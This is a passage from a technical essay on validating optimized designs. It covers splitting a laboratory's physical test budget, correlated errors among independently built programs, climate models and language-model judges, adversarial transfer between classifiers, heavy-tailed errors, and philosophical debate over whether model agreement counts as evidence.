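For a laboratory with tens of physical tests, neither theorem gives a useful guarantee. Both allow for an opponent who deliberately overfits, so the methods may work better in practice than the bounds suggest, but the laboratory would have to assume this without a guarantee. It can still limit feedback, as both methods do. Reporting only whether a design beat the previous best by a clear margin reveals at most one bit, compared with almost five for an exact score. Drawing new conditions for every design helps more, because the optimizer can't tune to conditions that won't be reused. Choosing the best result still introduces bias, so the chosen design needs a test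 that wasn't used to choose it.

### Dividing the physical budget

The laboratory therefore has to divide its physical tests into calibration runs, which may influence the search in any way, and final runs, which are used only to test one finished design. Suppose it can do 100 runs and has ten finalists, whose true success rates average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. It tries every finalist equally often, picks the one with the highest observed success rate, and uses the remaining runs to test it.

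| Runs per finalist | Final runs | True success rate of the chosen design | Its success rate in the calibration runs | Margin of error of the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 54% | 98% | ±11 points |
| 5 | 50 | 56% | 85% | ±14 points |
| 8 | 20 | 57% | 80% | ±22 points |
| 10 | 0 | 58% | 78% | No final test |

Moving the last 50 runs from the final test to calibration improves the chosen design by only two points. It also leaves the laboratory with only one estimate for that design, 78 per cent, which is 20 points too high. An even split is a reasonable starting point here. Extra calibration runs would help more if the finalists differed more, and nearly all the runs could go to the final test if one design were already clearly the best.

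It is easiest to set the number of final runs first, based on the precision or failure limit the laboratory wants to claim, and use the remaining runs for calibration. Calibration runs don't have to be chosen at random. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fits a surrogate to earlier trials and uses it to choose the next camera angle, table height and object position, with a limit of 100 real trials. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where simulation and reality differ most.

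Runs that train a simulator can't also measure its error, because the simulator will fit them too well. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses generated data to estimate how well a new decision rule, such as a treatment plan, would perform. To avoid the same problem, one of its methods splits the real data in half, fits the generative model to one half, and uses the other to calibrate the estimate.

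For the final runs, the laboratory freezes the design and the simulator, and only then draws the conditions at random. Prediction-powered inference is valid again because the design no longer changes. If the simulator reduces the number of trials needed by a quarter, as in SureSim's better cases, 50 final runs give about as much precision as 67 would without the simulator.

If the design fails, the engineers will use the final runs to find out why, and those runs become calibration data for the next version. That version needs new final runs, so a laboratory that expects a second attempt should reserve two sets. It should also allow for having two chances to pass. Splitting the 5 per cent risk of error equally between two attempts raises the upper limit on the failure rate after 30 runs without a failure only from 9.5 to 11.6 per cent, but the second attempt requires another 30 runs.

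## How far separately built models make the same mistakes

Physical tests are scarce, so engineers often check one model against another. The value of that check depends on how often models from separate teams are wrong about the same designs. Software researchers began measuring this in the 1980s by having many people write the same program. Climate scientists, aerodynamicists and language-model researchers have since made similar measurements.

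### How errors come to be shared

Two models can share an error even if their developers have never met. The examples in this table are invented.

| What two models share | How both can end up wrong |
|---|---|
| Equations | Two airflow solvers use the same approximation for turbulence |
| Constants | Two stent models take an alloy's strength from the same handbook, which misprints it |
| Calibration data | Two teams tune their models to wind-tunnel tests from the same faulty balance |
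| Libraries | Two robot simulators call the same collision routine |
| Meshing habits | Two analysts use a coarse mesh wherever they expect low stress |
| Training | Two programmers learned the same formula but not the special case in which it fails |
| People | An engineer changes employer and reuses old code and assumptions |

For a learned model, the training examples are the calibration data. Documentation can reveal some links between models, such as the Nvidia engine that two of PolySim's simulators share, but it doesn't reveal shared training. Two programmers with no code in common can still make the same mistake because the same part of the task is hard for both.

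### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs do fail independently.

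Twenty-seven students at two American universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. An earlier experiment had helped remove ambiguities from their specification, and they were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a shared set would have filtered out shared faults. The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs.

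If program i fails on a share pᵢ of inputs and failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) − Σ pᵢ·Π(1 − pⱼ),

where the last product covers every program except i. For n tests with K joint failures, the test statistic is

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 joint failures in a million tests. There were 1,255, which gives a z of 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at 99 per cent confidence. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, although independence predicts fewer than one such input. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one California program failed on all of those inputs.

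About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, each time on an input where the first also failed. A shared fault doesn't always produce shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results at limited precision, but this made programs fail together only eight times.

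Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not followed the method properly. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published about five years later, quotes their arguments and answers them. The critics called the work a small classroom exercise with too little testing. They also pointed to their own study of six flight-control programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

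Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' studies with published failure rates. The flight-control study counted identical faults but did not test whether failures coincided, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, so the programs had less room to differ. The best evidence on this point comes from a NASA experiment that used a method close to the critics' own and included 20 programs from four universities. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the analysis, which also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Another critic, Michael Lyu, later co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which still describes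 fault correlation as "debatable".

In the 1986 experiment, majority voting still reduced the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a vote of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote's failure rate would have been about 0.000001, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the actual rate by a factor of more than 30.

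### Why independent work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors work in complete isolation. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x, when the program is a random pick from all those that programmers might write for the task. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

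P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the failure rate of an average program, so the first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. When some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, so separately written programs fail together at a higher rate.

Suppose each program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on any of the hardest 10 per cent of inputs and never fails on the rest. An average program then fails on 1 per cent of inputs. If two programs failed independently across all inputs, they would fail together on 0.01 per cent of them. They actually fail together on 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.1 per cent, because programs fail only on hard inputs, so when one fails, the other's chance of failing rises from 1 to 10 per cent.

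In every row of the next table, an average program fails on 1 per cent of inputs. The rows differ only in how concentrated the difficulty is in a few inputs.

| Inputs that can cause failure | Chance of failure on each | Two programs fail together | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.1% | 90% | 0.9% | 1.08% |

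In the last row, the vote is slightly worse than a single program because most programs are wrong on the hard inputs and outvote the few that are right. Adding more programs makes the vote even worse, whereas in the second row, adding enough of them would bring the failure rate close to zero.

Eckhardt and Lee describe the average over all programs that might be written, so a particular pair can do better or worse. The difficulty of each input is also hard to estimate without many programs. In *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, Bishop and van der Meulen measured it from more than six thousand programs written for a single specification.

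The same algebra applies to simulators if x is a design and a failure is a large overestimate of its score. In the earlier example, three simulators each badly overrate one design in a hundred. If their errors are concentrated as in the second row of the table, the chance that 10,000 designs include at least one that all three badly overrate rises from about 1 per cent to about 63 per cent.

### Making teams use different methods

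Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or algorithms. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, set out the result. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the difficulty of input x under methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose method A fails only on one tenth of the inputs, its hard inputs, and has a 10 per cent chance of failure on each. Method B has the same chance of failure on a different tenth. A program using A and a program using B then never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the two programs fail together on 0.05 per cent of inputs, half the rate for two programs that both use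 A.

Separately built models share fewer mistakes when their methods have trouble with different inputs. Boeing's two fluid models for the underwater robot may have met this condition, since they made different assumptions about how water behaves. Rewriting the same equations in a second programming language would probably help much less. Popov and Littlewood think a negative covariance is unlikely in practice, because an input that is awkward under one method is often awkward under another. Littlewood and Miller treat a method as a series of decisions and show that different decisions make different behaviour likely. They found no simple rule, though, for how best to distribute the methods in a majority vote of three.

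Popov and Littlewood point out that running programs side by side and repairing them when they disagree makes each program more reliable but can also make them more alike. The remaining faults are then more likely to be shared. The same should happen when engineers tune several simulators to the same set of physical tests. Each simulator becomes more accurate near those tests, but agreement elsewhere is weaker evidence that the simulators are right than if each team had used its own data.

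### Programs written by AI

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with language models in place of students. It used five coding agents, which are programs that let a language model write and run code, with 23 models between them. Each combination wrote the missile program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

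Most of the failing programs made errors in the same piece of geometry. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs sometimes failed, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

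Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and the highest number from 10,469 to 419. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. That count makes voting look better than it was, because 27 of the 48 programs had no failures, and any group with at least two of them always had a correct majority. Such groups account for 10,296 of the 11,844. Of the other 7,000 groups, 1,548 never failed. Voting is still useful when nobody knows in advance which programs are flawless.

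Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They used 12 language models, 224 programming problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails five of 20 tests and another fails four, chance alone would give one shared failure on average. On ordinary inputs, 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest size allowed, 72 per cent did.

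A majority vote of five raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The source of the variety made a large difference:

| What varies within a group of five | Share of the possible gain if all five are the same | Share if at least two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
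| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

The calculation of the possible gain assumes that all tests are equally hard, so the shortfall includes the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. Nogueira and colleagues also excluded problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, so the percentages apply to tasks of medium difficulty.

By contrast, the unrelated C compilers that Yang and colleagues tested never produced the same wrong output, probably because most of their faults were in internal stages that differ greatly between compilers. The missile programs failed together mostly because of the geometry, which every programmer had to work out. Developing programs separately protects better against mistakes in building them than against difficulties in the task itself.

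### Families of climate models

Research centres run their own climate models, and scientists often average the projections with equal weight, but many of the models were developed from the same earlier models. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how similarly they simulate variations in temperature or rainfall. Models from the same institution were close together, as were models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of the same model. A follow-up on the next generation of models, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that they matched observations better but were still very similar to their predecessors, and that some also shared code and ideas with other models.

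Two models may produce similar output because they share an error or because both are accurate. Tracing their code avoids this ambiguity. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, 2022) traces the code of climate models and finds that some families tend to run relatively warm or cold. Suppose six of ten models descend from one program and project 4 degrees of warming, while four unrelated models project 3 degrees. The plain average is 3.6 degrees, but counting the family as a single model gives 3.2. Kuma reports that weighting by code or family can partly explain why the averages of two generations of models differ.

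Models can be linked by shared data as well as shared code. In *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble*, Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell list shared forcing data, such as past greenhouse gas levels, and shared validation data. They warn that such links can bias the ensemble's average and spread, and make the sample seem larger than it is.

In 2011, Pennell and Reichler compared 24 models' errors in simulating the climate of the twentieth century and concluded that the models carried about as much information as 7.5 to 9 independent ones. Even models from different centres had similar errors. This number helps in judging how much averaging reduces the errors that differ between models, but it doesn't measure an error they all share. For instance, many climate models put too much rain in a band south of the equator in the eastern Pacific, and averaging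 more of them doesn't remove the extra rain.

### Blind comparisons with measurements

A blind comparison measures the common error directly. Several teams predict the result of a physical test before they see it. If their predictions are M₁ to Mₙ, with average M̄, and the measurement is R, then

average of (Mᵢ − R)² = (M̄ − R)² + average of (Mᵢ − M̄)².

The average squared error of a group of models is the square of their common bias plus the variance of their predictions. Suppose three solvers predict drag values of 300, 310 and 320, and the measurement is 290. The average squared error is about 467, of which 400 comes from the common bias and 67 from the variance. An engineer who saw only the predictions could calculate only the 67.

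In 2000, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) tested a two-bladed wind turbine about 10 metres across in a very large NASA wind tunnel. It asked outside experts to predict the results blind, and they used 19 modelling tools.

| Conditions | Predicted power, compared with the measurement | Predicted bending force on the blades, compared with the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Steady head-on wind, no stall | 25% to 175% | 85% to 150% |
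| Higher winds, with stall | 30% to 275% | 60% to 125% |

Stall, which occurs when the air no longer follows a blade's surface, is hard to model, but the predictions varied widely even in the easy conditions. The spread alone showed that many of the tools were badly wrong, but not which ones or where in the range the true value lay.

The first drag prediction workshop of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, in 2001, is a clearer case of common bias. Eighteen participants used 14 flow solvers to calculate the forces on a model of an airliner's wing and body already tested in three wind tunnels. This comparison was not blind, because the test results were public. The predictions varied more than the organizers wanted, but most of the solvers predicted too much drag at zero lift. No type of mesh or turbulence model was consistently more accurate than the others.

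That bias probably arose partly because many participants treated the air next to the surface as turbulent from the nose backwards. On the physical model, part of the flow near the front was smooth, which produces less drag. Two teams could use different solvers, meshes and turbulence models and still share this assumption. The drag predictions were fairly accurate on average, but because of the bias, the scatter between them was not a full estimate of their error.

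### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, the figure would have been 33 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

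Goel and colleagues, also in 2025, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy, since two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. The basic form is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly, and do so independently, both will be right on 64 per cent of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so their expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 85 per cent, their similarity is 0.57. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that language models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

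The programming results seem to show the opposite. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failures, and the least similar pair was two of the better models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong, while the programming study counted the failed tests that models had in common. Multiple-choice questions also include tempting wrong answers. Whether better models fail more alike may well depend on the task, so a developer who uses two models to check each other has to measure their shared errors on that task.

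Researchers now convert such correlations into an effective number of votes, as Kohli did for panels of language-model judges in 2026. Afrin and Shihab give the formula for J judges whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as only 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred count as 1.98. The effective number of judges can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, no matter how many join the panel.

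Estimating ρ requires knowing the true quality of each answer, and researchers often use a stronger judge's score as a stand-in. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the stand-in looks like shared error. If the stronger judge scores an answer one point too high, every member of the panel appears to score it one point too low. They propose using two stand-ins with unrelated errors, and calculating one judge's errors from the first and another judge's from the second, so that noise in either doesn't create a false correlation. Physical measurements can cause the same problem. A faulty balance in a single wind tunnel would make every flow solver appear to share a bias, so it helps to test the same model in more than one tunnel.

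Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose three judges face four equally common kinds of question. In one panel, a different pair of judges fails on each of three kinds, and nobody fails on the fourth. In another panel, a different single judge fails on each of three kinds, and all three fail on the fourth. In both panels, every judge fails half the time and any two judges fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if their errors were independent. But all three judges fail together on a quarter of the questions in the second panel and on none in the first.

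### The Sandia objection

Engineers sometimes present agreement between two codes as evidence that both are right. In *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, a 2003 report from Sandia National Laboratories, Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf call the use of such comparisons for validation "improper and dangerous". They accept that comparing codes may help with verification, which checks that a code solves its equations correctly, but they consider other verification tasks better and more urgent.

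The triangle inequality makes the objection precise. Let A and B be two codes' predictions for the same design and R the real result. Then

|B − R| ≤ |B − A| + |A − R|.

Comparing the codes gives only the first term on the right, |B − A|. If a physical test has shown that A is within 3 units of reality, and B is within 2 units of A, then B is within 5 units of reality. But an engineer who has that test result can compare B with it directly and get the exact error instead of an upper limit. If nobody has tested the design, |A − R| is unknown and the inequality sets no limit on B's error, even when the two codes agree perfectly.

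Agreement between two programs can still be informative if they are rarely wrong together. In the example where 10 per cent of inputs are hard, one program is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs and two are wrong together on only 0.1 per cent, so agreement is a good sign. But finding that 0.1 per cent requires comparing both programs with the right answers on similar inputs. For simulators, that means physical tests, and a search for unusual designs soon leaves the region those tests cover. Trucano and colleagues are therefore right about new designs, where nobody has measured how often the codes are wrong together.

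Disagreement is much easier to interpret. The same inequality can be written as

|A − B| ≤ |A − R| + |B − R|,

so at least one of the codes must be wrong by half the difference between them or more. This holds whatever the real result is and however closely related the codes are. For the bead in oil, the two drag formulas differed by 3.6 millinewtons at 6 cm/s, so at least one of them was wrong by 1.8 or more. The difference of 0.1 at 1 cm/s guarantees an error of only 0.05, yet in the narrow pipe both formulas were wrong by about 2.

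## How much independence is enough against an optimizer

How well several simulators protect a search depends on how correlated their errors are, how many designs the search tries, and whether it draws designs at random or steers towards high scores.

### The effective number under search

Suppose J simulators make errors with the same standard deviation σ and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of the summed error consists of J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

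v = σ²·[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

Here v = σ²/N, where N = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) is the effective number from the previous section. As J grows, v falls towards ρσ² and N rises towards 1/ρ.

Afrin and Shihab put this variance into the first section's bound on the winner's average overstatement, which becomes √(2v ln K). Since v = σ²/N, this equals the bound for searching K^(1/N) designs with one simulator. With ρ = 0.5 and unlimited simulators, N is 2, so searching 100 million designs has the same 4.29σ bound as searching 10,000 designs with one simulator. The exact averages for independent normal errors are close, at 4.04σ and 3.85σ respectively.

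For a search of 100 million designs, the table gives the size of the single-simulator search with the same bound.

| Simulators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 460 | 1,600 | 215,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 33 | 25,000 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 6 | 10,000 |

Three simulators whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 give a smaller bound than any number of simulators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. An engineer who can add one more simulator should therefore look for one with different errors, even if it is somewhat less accurate than another of the usual kind.

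The variance also limits how much quality is lost in the search. If w is the selected design and b is the one with the highest true quality, w scored at least as high as b, so q(b) − q(w) is at most e(w) − e(b). That difference can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors, which averages at most 2√(2v ln K).

Afrin and Shihab measured these quantities for reward models. Two small language models each wrote 32 answers to every prompt, and a panel of reward models picked the answer with the highest mean score. A panel of four models from three families had an effective number of only about 1.5. Using this panel instead of one reward model reduced the winner's overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other, in standardized units. The winner's shortfall from the best available answer fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to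 1.45. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, whose noise makes the effective number look too low.

In a further test they used mathematics problems with known answers, which avoids that difficulty. At least one of the 32 answers was right for about 37 per cent of the problems. Selecting an answer by the best single judge's score gave a right answer for 7.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 10.0 per cent using the mean of five judges' scores and 10.8 per cent using the lowest of the five. With 120 test problems, none of the other combining rules was reliably better or worse than the mean.

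### What agreement cannot rule out

Suppose three simulators score a bracket at 11, 12 and 13. Its true score may be 12, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or 7, with errors of 4, 5 and 6. The simulators' scores and their spread are the same in both cases.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Take any quantity h that varies from design to design and averages zero. Add h(x) to the true quality of each design and subtract it from every simulator's error:

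q′(x) = q(x) + h(x), and eⱼ′(x) = eⱼ(x) − h(x) for every simulator j.

All the scores stay the same, so no calculation that uses only the scores can tell the two cases apart. Adding simulators doesn't help if their errors may contain h as well. The engineer needs either an outside measurement or an assumption about the form of the errors. CARE, a method for combining judges, assumes that the scores are a mixture of quality and shared distortions. In the mathematics test it picked a right answer for 9.2 per cent of the problems, no better than the plain mean.

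Outside measurements can be expensive if the aim is to certify a whole search. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on the winner's overstatement without assuming normal errors, using pairs of checked answers to estimate the error variance. With 80 pairs, the limit was as wide as the range of possible errors, so it ruled nothing out. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs. Physically testing only the design that the search returns costs far less, but it answers a narrower question.

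### Counting shared blind spots

The variance formula describes averages, but a rule that ranks designs by their worst score fails only when every simulator scores the same design too high. The engineer therefore has to count how many designs this happens to.

Suppose again that each simulator badly overrates one design in a hundred, but that a tenth of these errors fall on the same designs for every simulator. These shared blind spots make up 0.1 per cent of all designs, and the remaining errors are independent. The table gives the average number of designs, out of 10,000 drawn at random, that every simulator badly overrates.

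| Simulators | Independent errors | With shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 10.0 |

The second simulator provides nearly all the benefit that extra simulators can. In this example, the correlation between two simulators' bad errors is only about 0.1. By the variance formula, three simulators are still worth 2.5 independent ones, but this correlation makes a design that fools all three a thousand times more common than if the errors were independent.

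Physical tests can find such blind spots with far fewer trials if the engineer tests only designs that all three simulators accept. Suppose the 10,000 designs include 100 good ones, and all three simulators accept these and the ten blind spots. Testing 28 of the 110 accepted designs at random gives a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one blind spot. Drawing at random from all 10,000 would take about 2,600 tests to give the same chance.

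### An optimizer that climbs to the overlap

All these counts assume that designs are sampled at random. An optimizer that follows the slope of the score can reach a blind spot that random sampling would almost never hit.

Suppose simulator A overrates designs near x = 3 and simulator B overrates designs near x = 5, with errors of

10·exp(−(x − 3)²/2) and 10·exp(−(x − 5)²/2).

The designs in this region are worth nothing, and the best accurately scored design elsewhere is worth 5. At x = 4 both errors are 6.1, so a worst-score rule picks the worthless design. Subtracting the spread makes no difference because the two scores are equal. The search is protected when the flaws are far enough apart. If B's flaw were at x = 7 instead, the best compromise would be at x = 5 with a worst score of only 1.4, and the rule would pick the design worth 5.

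If the design has ten variables, each between 0 and 10, and the two flaws are still 2 apart, designs that score above 5 in both simulators fill less than two trillionths of the space. A random search of 100 million designs has less than a 0.02 per cent chance of finding one, but an optimizer that starts close enough to detect the slopes in the scores can follow them to one.

Image classifiers provide the best evidence on how often separately trained models have overlapping flaws. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. By 2013, researchers had noticed that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fooled others that had a different number of layers or were trained on different images.

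Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the overlap on handwritten digits. For each image, they looked for changes at right angles to one another that each fooled a source network. They found 44 such directions on average, and about 25 of them also fooled a deeper network not used in the search. Random combinations of the directions fooled the source 99 per cent of the time and the deeper network 89 per cent. The overlap was smaller between two convolutional networks, a type designed for images. About 15 directions fooled the source and two of them also fooled the second network, though random combinations still fooled the second network 63 per cent of the time.

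They also compared a neural network with two simpler kinds of classifier. Each classifier has a boundary where its answer changes. For most pairs of classifiers and most directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either, so a change that went slightly past one boundary usually crossed both. Even when one network had trained on adversarial examples as a defence, the average distance to the source classifier's boundary was 1.64 and the gap between the boundaries was 0.63, while the attack used changes of size 5. An optimizer that pushes an exploit further than it needs to fool one simulator may likewise fool the others.

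Exploits don't always transfer. Tramèr and colleagues built a version of the digit task on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models, which fits Littlewood and Miller's argument for using different methods. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that transfer depends heavily on what the two detectors share, such as the underlying network, pretraining or training data, and that the kind of attack determines which of these matters most. It also warns that a low transfer rate may reflect a badly matched pair rather than a robust target. If an exploit of one simulator fails in a second, that is therefore weak evidence that the second is hard to exploit.

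Hardening models against attack can make their remaining flaws more alike. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that attacks made on 36 networks trained on adversarial examples transfer better than attacks made on ordinary networks. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), hardened classifiers had similar sensitivities even when their architectures differed, and a simple attack transferred between them about as well as one designed for transfer. Patching several simulators against the same list of known exploits may carry a similar risk.

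All of this evidence comes from learned models and small changes to ordinary inputs, so it applies most directly to surrogates and protein predictors. Two solvers built on different equations may have less overlap in their errors, but that overlap still needs to be measured.

### When a few errors are enormous

The bound √(2v ln K) also relies on large errors being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Simulator errors might be heavy-tailed if most designs get nearly correct scores but a few trigger a numerical failure that returns an absurd one.

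*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about a selector that accepts only designs whose score q + e exceeds a threshold t, where quality q and error e are independent. If e is heavy-tailed and q has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the accepted designs approaches that of all designs as t rises, so the benefit of selection disappears. If the tail of e falls faster than every exponential and q has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted designs grows without limit as t rises.

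For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, and true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The errors then have a standard deviation of 0.87, and their average of 1.5 doesn't affect the ranking.

| Designs searched | Typical largest error, above average | True quality of the winner | The same with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | About 0.2 | 2.9 |
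| 100 million | 460 | Below 0.01 | 4.3 |

With these heavy-tailed errors, a longer search finds worse designs, because the top-scoring design is almost always the one with the largest error. Normally distributed errors don't have this effect.

The rule for combining scores matters much more here than it did for the reward models. If three simulators have independent errors and each design gets the mean of its three scores, the largest error among 10,000 designs is about 10 above average, because one enormous error is enough to raise the mean. Using the worst of the three scores instead keeps the largest error less than 2 above average, because all three simulators would have to make an enormous error on the same design. Neither rule helps if the simulators share their enormous errors.

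Light tails aren't enough, because the error may depend on the quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The simulator is exact for designs more than one standard deviation from average. For the rest, the mediocre designs, its error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet at a high threshold nearly all the accepted designs are mediocre ones with large positive errors, and their average quality never rises above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but it is 1 because selection favours the best of the mediocre designs.) They suggest that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall during long optimization against reward models in 2023, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

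### Philosophers on agreement as evidence

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether agreement between imperfect models is evidence that they are right. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) surveys the debate, which began with the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He proposed treating one problem with several models that make different simplifications and trusting the results they share.

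William Wimsatt developed the idea of robustness in 1981, calling a result robust if it stays the same under several derivations that are at least partly independent. He also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people assume the derivations are independent without good evidence. Michael Weisberg's 2006 procedure is to find a result that several models share, identify the assumption they have in common, state that the assumption leads to the result, and look for conditions under which it doesn't. His main example, which holds in many models of predator and prey populations, is that a poison that kills both will raise the number of prey.

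According to *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010), Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that robustness lacks a proper definition. Rival models of the same thing can't be logically independent, because if one is true, the others are false. The models may also all give the same result because they share an assumption, whether or not the result is true of the world. This is the philosophical counterpart of Afrin and Shihab's proof.

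Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni replied in 2010 with the narrower claim that varying one doubtful simplification can show that a result doesn't depend on it. This should raise confidence in the result if the remaining assumptions are realistic and the alternative simplifications are unlikely to distort it in the same way. By this standard, if a gait works under three different contact models, the engineer can stop worrying about the contact model but learns nothing about the assumption that the robot's limbs are rigid, which all three runs share.

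Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, rejects the reasoning behind this reply. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show that a person weighs 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong in the same way. The person's weight causes the readings, so their agreement is no surprise if the person really weighs 300 pounds. Nothing comparable connects a fact about the world to the output of several models with false assumptions. Even if their shared result is true, their agreement remains unexplained unless there are separate grounds for thinking each model is adequate for the purpose. A simulator's record in physical tests could provide such grounds, but only for designs like those tested.

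In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked whether the conditions for trusting agreement hold for climate projections and called the findings "disappointing". Agreement between current models did not show that a hypothesis about the future climate was probably true. Dethier accepts that agreement is a poor guide but blames the reliance on agreement rather than the models, which may be more informative when scientists use them in other ways.

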